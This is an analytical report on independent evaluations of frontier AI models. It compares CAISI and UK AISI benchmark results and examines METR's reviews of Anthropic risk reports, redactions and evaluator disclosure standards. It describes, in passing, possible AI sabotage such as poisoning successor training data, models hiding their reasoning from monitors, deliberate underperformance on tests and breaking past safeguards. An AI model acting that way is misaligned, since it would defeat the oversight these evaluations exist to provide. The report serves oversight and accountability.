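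| **ARC-AGI-2** | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three benchmarks, on which its model trailed by 14 to 17 points. On the other four, the two models were about level on average.

CAISI combined its results with a method from school testing, in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

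1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three times in four. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. An evaluator who left out hacking and abstract reasoning would have found a smaller gap.

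The choice of tests explains most of this disagreement, and the reproduced GPQA score makes a faulty installation unlikely. It is less clear why V4 Pro did worse on the other tests. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks on which its model scored well, or it may have trained the model to do well on popular ones. Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking benchmark is public and V4 Pro did badly on that too.

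Both sides had an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the standards institute NIST. In NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation, the US commerce secretary said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". In 2026 CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop unwelcome scores, but it could still choose tests on which American models already had an advantage. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check that part of the result even though they have the model's weights.

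#### Where independent evaluators disagree

Independent evaluators sometimes disagree with each other about a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. But *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, for the view that GLM-5.2's agentic and coding abilities are similar to Opus 4.8's.

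CAISI had reproduced Z.ai's scores on two other benchmarks, so it probably set the model up correctly. Differences between the tests are again the most likely cause. This explanation is less certain than the one for V4 Pro, because nobody has compared the evaluators' methods task by task.

A detail as small as the developer's recommended prompt can also change the result. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. The prompt only asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. It may have helped the grading software find the answer, or matched the format Z.ai used in training. Z.ai had published the prompt, so a team that missed it would have recorded a lower score through carelessness rather than lack of access.

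The British and American institutes agreed closely about GLM-5.2. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI reached the same conclusion from its own 70 short tasks. On UK AISI's longer simulated attacks, however, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The results varied more with the type of task than with the institute. The agreement is good evidence that neither institute made a large mistake, though they could share some errors because CAISI runs its tests with software that UK AISI developed. UK AISI made no special effort to get the open models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

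Some gaps have no known explanation. In early July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. About two weeks later, a joint report by CAISI and UK AISI gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark. Neither report explains the difference. It could be due to chance or a small change in the set-up, and it is too small to support much of a conclusion about skill or access.

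Teams with the same weights may still test different products. CAISI ran a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, which it believed Z.ai also served to customers, instead of using Z.ai's API. It warns that tests through the API could give different results, especially for safeguards, because a company can add filters to its own service. If an evaluator who used Z.ai's API reported more refusals than CAISI, added filters would be the first thing to check.

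## Does internal evidence change outside reviewers' conclusions, and how free are they to say so?

In METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, confidential evidence has often changed how much METR trusts a particular argument, but it has not yet led METR to reject the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR has published harsh criticism, but until autumn 2026 Anthropic could have blocked it. In November the company withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

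These reviews come closest to testing what internal evidence adds, because the reviewer and the company stay the same while the access changes. In a risk report, a company argues that its models are safe enough, so METR mostly judged that argument and ran few new tests.

### The 2025 pilot

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successors' training data. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's review of it, sample data from alignment tests and answers to METR's questions.

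METR agreed with the conclusion, but the confidential answers weakened one of the arguments for it. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. This argument is less reassuring if training penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may have learned to leave them out. Anthropic first told METR that the pressure on the model's reasoning during training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

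Other confidential material, about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, made METR more confident that the conclusion covered both models, although METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to develop them.

The published documents understate how much METR and Anthropic disagreed during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, and Anthropic had dealt with many of the original complaints by then.

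Similarly, in August 2026, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it noticed a set that its search for break-ins had missed. This set contained the fourth incident. In both cases, the company looked harder at its own records because of an outsider's request, and METR didn't need any special skill to have this effect.

### Spring 2026: a survey of 16 people

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main worry was that a model able to do AI research might speed up AI progress dramatically. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

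The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The results would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any number.

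Eleven of the 16 people surveyed chose the lowest option. Anthropic messaged the other five directly to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but it thought employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic had also followed up only the answers that implied more danger, so anyone who had underestimated the model had no similar prompt to reconsider.

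One of the five participants never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, so METR considered the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct the phrase and wrote a second version of its review without the complaint. However, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and in the key table they answered questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its experiments with software developers suggested they can't.

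Another objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which tried to rule out only full automation. AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's confidential material, including examples of the model's mistakes, was meaningful further evidence. But METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report.

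A hurried reader could easily miss this, because METR's summary table has "Agree" beside the main claim and METR labeled none of the problems "critical". It reserved that label for problems that made it disagree with a key conclusion.

The spring dispute was about reasoning. METR needed access to see how Anthropic had worded the questionnaire, but once METR published the wording, readers didn't have to trust METR to see why "below 50%" doesn't establish "very low".

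### October and November 2026: judgements that readers can't check

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in earlier reports to low. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the new estimate was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

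Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to METR than the public evidence suggested, because METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Readers know that these examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, but they can't tell whether METR gave them too much weight.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on this work between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power, the scores of unreleased models and its forecasts for a future one. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still didn't have unrestricted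 access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was free to share these main conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

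METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR to interpret the evidence well, as well as to report it honestly. Another team with the same documents might have reached a different estimate.

The public evidence supports a wide range of views. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

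He also observes that the scores of unreleased models made a difference. They make it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, which someone who looked only at public models could still argue. This is one of the few places where outsiders can see what the internal data added.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's public risk report of August described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

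The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. Anyone who could read both versions would have noticed the omission, so catching it depended almost entirely on access.

The private report and the other internal data seem to have influenced METR's verdict too. In a companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

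### Did access cause the changes?

Comparing the reviews with each other can't answer this, because almost everything else changed as well.

| Published | Models | Question | METR's time | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025** | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Is the risk of sabotage very low? | About 10 weeks | Review before publication; no changes made |
| **May 2026** | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Is the risk from automated research very low? | About 7 weeks | Veto and redaction; neither used |
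| **20 October 2026** | Models as of July 2026 | Is the risk from misalignment low? | "Relatively lightweight" | Veto and redaction; neither used |
| **5 November 2026** | Released and unreleased models | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | 11 weeks | Redaction of non-public information; used heavily |

Access didn't grow steadily. The October 2026 reviewers had only the internal report, while the 2025 team could also question employees and request more documents. The models became much more capable over the year, which would have made a careful reviewer more worried even with the same access. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research before the August report, and METR gained practice over the series.

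METR's descriptions of its own reasoning are better evidence, since in each review it gave some account of what had influenced its conclusions. Even these depend on people correctly judging in hindsight what they would have thought without the confidential material. METR could remove some of the doubt with little effort by recording its verdict on the public version before opening the private one.

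### What a veto can hide

Anthropic held a general veto over METR's spring review but left the text alone. It redacted the November assessment heavily, although its stated right then covered only non-public information. This probably reflects what METR had seen. The spring review was mostly about a badly worded questionnaire, while the November assessment drew on some of the company's most commercially valuable data. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, because there is nothing to redact if the evaluator sees nothing sensitive.

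Readers can at least tell that something was redacted if the evaluator may disclose it, but a vetoed review leaves no sign that it existed. METR had an important protection against this in spring 2026 because Anthropic allowed it to tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if no review had appeared.

Suppose the invented white-box team reviews 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous. It correctly reports a danger in 180 and raises a false alarm on 16. The companies veto half of the correct reports and half of the false alarms, but allow every report that finds no danger. Then 98 reports are never published, and 90 of them concern dangerous models. A reader who knows that a review took place, but sees no report, should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 92%. If one review in ten also produces no report for unrelated reasons, such as illness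 or a lost contract, the chance is still about 54%. A reader who doesn't know about the review has no reason to change the original estimate of 20%.

Even an unused veto could have influenced what METR wrote, because reviewers who know that a company can stop publication may soften their wording before anyone asks them to. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but didn't change any conclusions, and METR said much the same about the 2025 pilot. Neither statement rules out self-censorship in the first draft. But the spring review contains enough blunt criticism to suggest that METR didn't hold back much.

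METR has said since the spring that it wants companies to be able to redact sensitive information but not to veto a whole review. It handled evidence on terms like these in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR could tell readers that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, which it couldn't have said about the November assessment.

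### When a company only answers yes or no

OpenAI gave METR an attestation that its internal results did not conflict with METR's findings. Such attestations usually come without the evidence. They are still better than silence, because a company that knew of a contradictory result would have to lie or refuse to sign. But a company can truthfully say that its results "did not conflict" with an evaluator's findings even when the two differ substantially. Suppose an evaluator measures 40% on a set of hacking tasks and concludes that the model is below a danger threshold of 80%. If the company's own team had measured 70%, the company could honestly say that its results were consistent with that conclusion. Readers would not learn about the 30-point gap, or that the model was much closer to the threshold than the evaluator thought.

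In the 2025 pilot, METR asked for more specific statements by giving Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured abilities. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best the company had seen internally. The second assumption matters when comparing evaluators, because a company can deny it to warn an outside team that its score is too low without revealing the company's own score.

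METR also tried to make false answers risky. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's responses, and it got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers know which questions it asked but not which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

Honest people can also sign a statement that is wrong. Anthropic gave its first answer about training pressure in response to this checklist, and corrected it only because METR asked a follow-up question. An attestation without that follow-up would have left METR with a mistaken belief.

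### Payment, and who chooses the reviewer

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR's home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

Free tokens are a modest conflict of interest compared with a fee. METR's dependence on access seems more serious, because other donors could pay for its tokens but only Anthropic can let it back in. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team that works in the company's offices, on its equipment, can hardly avoid some operational dependence.

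Companies also choose which evaluators get access. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing in September 2026. About five weeks later, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Both decisions may have had good reasons, but a company that can choose its evaluators has influence over the published record even if it never edits their reports.

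The effect can be large without anyone being dishonest. Suppose five equally competent teams would give the same model scores on a test of dangerous abilities that vary with a standard deviation of six points, as in the earlier example. A company that always invited the lowest-scoring team would get results about seven points below the average.

METR's history is some evidence against the worst version of this suspicion. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in the autumn Anthropic gave it more access. But we can't infer from one company's treatment of one evaluator what others would do. Anthropic had also publicly committed to outside assessment by then, so dropping its best-known critic would have looked bad.

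### Why companies keep the evidence secret

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company wants evaluators to see this material and publish reasoned conclusions in its place.

Outsiders have sometimes found such reasons convincing. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions, and METR judged that they struck a reasonable balance. The redacted passages included details of how Anthropic filters its training data, and publishing them would plausibly have helped competitors. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some of what it had removed, and Anthropic did. This kind of review is a useful check because someone without the company's interest in secrecy judges whether the information deserves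 protection.

Anthropic justified the November redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument. If the evidence shows how to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing it might speed up the race that worries METR. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

The argument is also weaker when somebody asks to see the evidence in confidence. A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 4 December White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that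 withholding material from publication doesn't rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because the reasons in White's letter concern what rivals would learn. Anthropic could let the committee read the report under supervision, which would address the objection it might raise that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Mowshowitz supports a call for the US Congress to subpoena the company.

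In September Cotra, a METR employee giving her personal views, raised concerns about this kind of secrecy, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Six weeks later, METR had to ask the public to rely on its judgement for much of the November assessment.

### What would make an embedded evaluator independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for outside evaluation, published an open letter on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

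- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make a payment depend on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different views and expertise, and encourages them to say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a limited time.
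- Companies don't retaliate, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Several signatories work for organisations that would embed evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, so they have an interest in the practice spreading. The conditions mostly constrain the companies, but the ban on other significant business would also exclude some potential evaluators. It is unclear how the ban would apply to Accenture, because its joint investment with Anthropic is for evaluation itself.

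A general veto like the one in the spring and October reviews would clearly break these rules. The November redactions might not, because data that could accelerate a competitor is plausibly intellectual property. A company could therefore meet all five conditions and still withhold most of the evidence behind an important finding. The second condition would help most. If two organisations had read the same confidential data and both estimated a factor of about two, readers would have less need to trust either of them.

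### The complaint about ideology

Critics who object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism argue that if METR's staff, for example, expect disaster, they will read ambiguous evidence as alarming. Others complain that evaluators are too close to the companies, which would bias them toward reassuring interpretations.

METR seems neither determined to find catastrophe, since it repeatedly agreed that the risk was low, nor eager to please Anthropic, since it criticized the survey. Mowshowitz, who himself expected rapid acceleration, says that the METR team did not and that its own results surprised it. This is somewhat reassuring, though people who sincerely try to be fair can still misjudge evidence in either direction.

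An evaluator's beliefs matter more when readers can't check the evidence. Readers don't need to share METR's outlook to see that a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can't show that a risk is very low. The complaint about METR's beliefs has more force against the November assessment, where METR had to weigh ambiguous evidence that its critics can't examine. If an organisation with different sympathies replaced METR, the public would still have to accept one evaluator's judgement. Having both organisations read the same material would show whether their sympathies affect their conclusions.

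## What should an evaluation report say about access?

Readers need to know what the evaluators could do with the model, what the company told them, how much time and computing power they had, and who could stop them from publishing. Existing standards cover the test itself fairly well but cover the evaluators' dealings with the company less fully. Company reports from spring 2025 left out much of what one standard recommends, including a full account of elicitation.

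### What the existing standards cover

Six documents bear on the question. They have different purposes, which explains some of the gaps.

- AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025.
- STREAM, also from 2025, is a checklist for companies that publish benchmark results on chemical and biological risks.
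- OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 ends with a list of what outside evaluators should disclose.
- NIST AI 800-2 is American guidance on running tests of AI models and reporting the results.
- ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is Canadian government guidance for evaluators of every kind.
- The EU's Code of Practice governs, among other things, what companies must give their evaluators.

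| Item | Where the standards cover it |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | STREAM (exact version); OpenAI (model and reasoning setting); ISED (version, settings and system prompt) |
| **Depth of access** | STREAM and OpenAI (only which safeguards were on, and tools); EU Code (companies must give "appropriate" access) |
| **Information received** | OpenAI (only guidance on elicitation); EU Code (companies must give "appropriate" information) |
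| **Dates and staff time** | OpenAI (running time and effort allowed); STREAM (time for interpreting results before release); EU Code (at least 20 business days for most evaluations) |
| **Computing budget** | OpenAI (turns, tokens, attempts and cost); STREAM (number of runs) |
| **Elicitation** | STREAM and OpenAI (methods used); ISED (prompts and settings); NIST AI 800-2 (under the name "performance optimisation") |
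| **Conflicts of interest** | AEF-1; ISED |

The lists in STREAM, OpenAI's playbook and ISED's guidance omit publication terms, so a report could meet all three without mentioning that the company had a veto. None of the three covers access that the evaluators requested but didn't get, or access they had but didn't use. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter comes closest, with its condition that evaluators disclose their access and terms. It names AEF-1 as one example of such conditions and says that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it.

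OpenAI's list is the most helpful for explaining why two scores differ. Besides the items in the table, it covers the type of claim, the content of the tasks, and the checks for anything that could distort the result, including cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance, and test answers that the model saw in training or looked up. Evaluators should also report how confirmed cases changed the score. All of this is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which gives a company wide discretion to withhold details.

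OpenAI has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its models, and it is also helping to set the formal standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessments. The announcement summarises the playbook's list as the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources and the validity checks. If Appia's criteria cover only these items, they will describe the test in detail but omit the terms agreed between evaluator and company.

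ISED expects evaluators to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default, and to give more detail for systems that pose more risk. ISED is less specific than OpenAI about computing budgets, but it does expect evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

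NIST AI 800-2 and the EU Code contribute mainly to the design of tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes three design principles from the NIST guidance: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The network adds that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but that whether they should also prompt every model in the same way depends on what they want to learn. Two reports can therefore be comparable even if the teams used different prompts, as long as both reports describe them. The EU Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, and a second team could probably not reproduce one without knowing what access the first team had.

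#### What a checklist can miss

AEF-1's rules on independence require that the company not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that evaluators disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist's specific questions miss common conflicts. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

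While METR was assessing Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Readers could learn of the talks from METR's own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source. A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in the report's AEF-1 checklist, so readers would have had to learn it elsewhere.

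The clause on control also covers only the company under evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, it would allow one company to control its rival's evaluator. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

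Bak-Coleman is right that the specific questions are too narrow. His criticism applies less well to the general duty to disclose conflicts, which would cover most of his examples if evaluators took it seriously. A checklist needs both the specific questions and the general duty, because evaluators can easily answer a narrow question truthfully without telling the reader anything, and they can easily overlook a broad one.

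### How far company reports meet the STREAM standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three company reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available at the time.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test is built and scored, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and how the results are interpreted. Some criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for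 comment.

| Company report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | Questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| **o3** | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| **Claude Opus 4** | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. No report met the other seven. In particular, none gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or said concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

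The missing detail on elicitation is the most serious of these gaps for anyone comparing evaluators. Without that detail, an outside team that scores lower than the company can't tell whether it overlooked a technique. Reed and colleagues think companies may withhold these details because they could help attackers or have commercial value.

The o3 report also shows how a small choice of method can hide progress between models. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but the report didn't explain how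 the choice might affect the result.

The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so these scores don't show that they broke any promises. The three researchers also helped to write STREAM, and they accept that other people might apply it differently. They recommended repeating the comparison on newer reports, since reporting seemed to them to be getting more detailed. Reuel and colleagues later audited published results more generally and found less reason for optimism.

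### A one-page access statement

The items in these standards, and the ones they omit, fit into eleven fields. The last column gives the inference that fails when each field is left empty.

| Field | What to state | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The type of claim, and the user or attacker it concerns | Whether two results conflict at all |
| **Model** | Exact version and settings, and any difference from the public product | Whether the result applies to what customers use |
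| **Depth of access** | Each kind separately: safeguards on or off, chain of thought, token probabilities, fine-tuning, activations, weights | How much a null result is worth |
| **Information received** | Documents, internal results, interviews, and advice from the company's engineers | Whether a high score reflects skill or inside knowledge |
| **Time** | Start and end dates, and person-days | Whether the team had a realistic chance of finding more |
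| **Budget** | Tokens per attempt, number of attempts, and cost | Whether two scores differ only because one team stopped earlier |
| **Elicitation** | Harness, methods tried, and whether the score was still rising | How far the score may understate the model |
| **Requests refused** | Each request, the answer and the reason | Whether the team or the company set the limits |
| **Access unused** | What the team had but didn't use, and why | Whether the work was as deep as the access |
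| **Non-public evidence** | Which conclusions depend on it, and what the team would conclude without it | Which conclusions they can check |
| **Terms and interests** | Who chose and paid the evaluators, who could redact or block the report, and staff's ties to AI companies | Whether other results may have gone unpublished |

The field for refused requests would show who is responsible for a weak test, which can't be learned from the scores. If an outside team reports 40% on a set of hacking tasks and used only the public API, the company is responsible if it refused the team's request for a helpful-only model, but the team is responsible if it never asked for one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses what an agreement between evaluator and company should contain, notes that it may be hard to foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need. Evaluators will therefore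 make some requests during the evaluation, and the original contract won't show how the company answered them.

Unused access matters because readers tend to assume that a team used all the access it had. In the earlier invented example, the chance of danger was 2.5% after a white-box team's null result and 15% after a black-box team's. Suppose a team has access to the activations but runs out of time and only sends prompts. The chance of danger after its null result is then 15%, as it is for the black-box team. If the report mentioned the white-box access but not the lack of time, readers would put the chance at 2.5%, a sixth of what it should be.

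METR's spring review of Anthropic is a good example of how to report on non-public evidence. METR told readers what it would probably have concluded from the risk report alone. This is more useful than a list of redactions because it shows how much of the argument depends on evidence readers can't see.

Evaluators can write most of the statement before the first test, because they already know the terms, the depth of access and the planned budget. Only the last details have to wait for the results. Writing this part early also makes it harder to forget, once the results look good, that the company declined a request.

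### The statement filled in for one evaluation

UK AISI's April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is more open than most. The table below shows the statement for its main test, "The Last Ones". Empty cells mark facts the account doesn't give, though some may be in UK AISI's other publications.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Capability: whether the model can attack a small, weakly defended business network once someone has given it a way in |
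| **Model: name** | Claude Mythos Preview |
| **Model: exact checkpoint** | |
| **Depth of access: prompts and tools** | UK AISI ran the model in a harness connected to a simulated network |
| **Depth of access: safeguards, fine-tuning, internals** | |
| **Information received** | |
| **Time: test dates and person-days** | |
| **Budget** | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt; ten attempts |
| **Elicitation** | Explicit instructions to attack; UK AISI expected scores to rise further with a bigger budget |
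| **Requests refused** | |
| **Access unused** | |
| **Non-public evidence** | |
| **Terms and interests** | UK AISI is a government body |
| **Terms: company's rights over the text** | |

The gaps hardly affect the main finding. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack, which shows that it can, whether UK AISI had three days or three months to test it.

The failure in the second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is harder to interpret. If the safeguards were on, some of the failed attempts might have been refusals. If the team had only a few days, it might have lacked time to adjust its harness after the model got stuck. These possibilities should worry a reader to different degrees, and the information missing from the empty cells would distinguish them.

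The checkpoint mattered most, since the newer one UK AISI tested later did better on both simulations. Anyone comparing UK AISI's first result with another team's would need to know which checkpoint the other team had, and they couldn't tell that from the name "Mythos Preview".

Several of the gaps would be easy to fill. Stating the test dates, the person-days spent and whether the safeguards were on would reveal almost nothing about how the model works. METR published its dates and staff time for the November assessment, even though that assessment dealt with far more sensitive material.

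### Security and trade secrets

The reasons that companies give for limiting access, misuse and commercial sensitivity, apply to evaluation reports too.

ISED proposes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators give different amounts of detail to three audiences. The public gets enough detail to understand the result but not enough to misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can see more under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the weaknesses it has to fix. If the test questions are themselves hazardous, evaluators can publish how they built and checked them, with invented examples in place of the real ones.

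An evaluation report can give readers enough detail to judge how serious a weakness is without enabling them to copy the attack. When OpenAI described UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards, it reported how widely the attack worked and that the testers had automated it, but left out the method.

Most of the access statement needs even less protection. It would record, for example, that evaluators fine-tuned the model, but not which data they used. Entries on information received and requests refused are harder to publish safely, because the title of an internal document can reveal confidential information. A general description, such as "results of two internal sabotage tests", would usually be enough.

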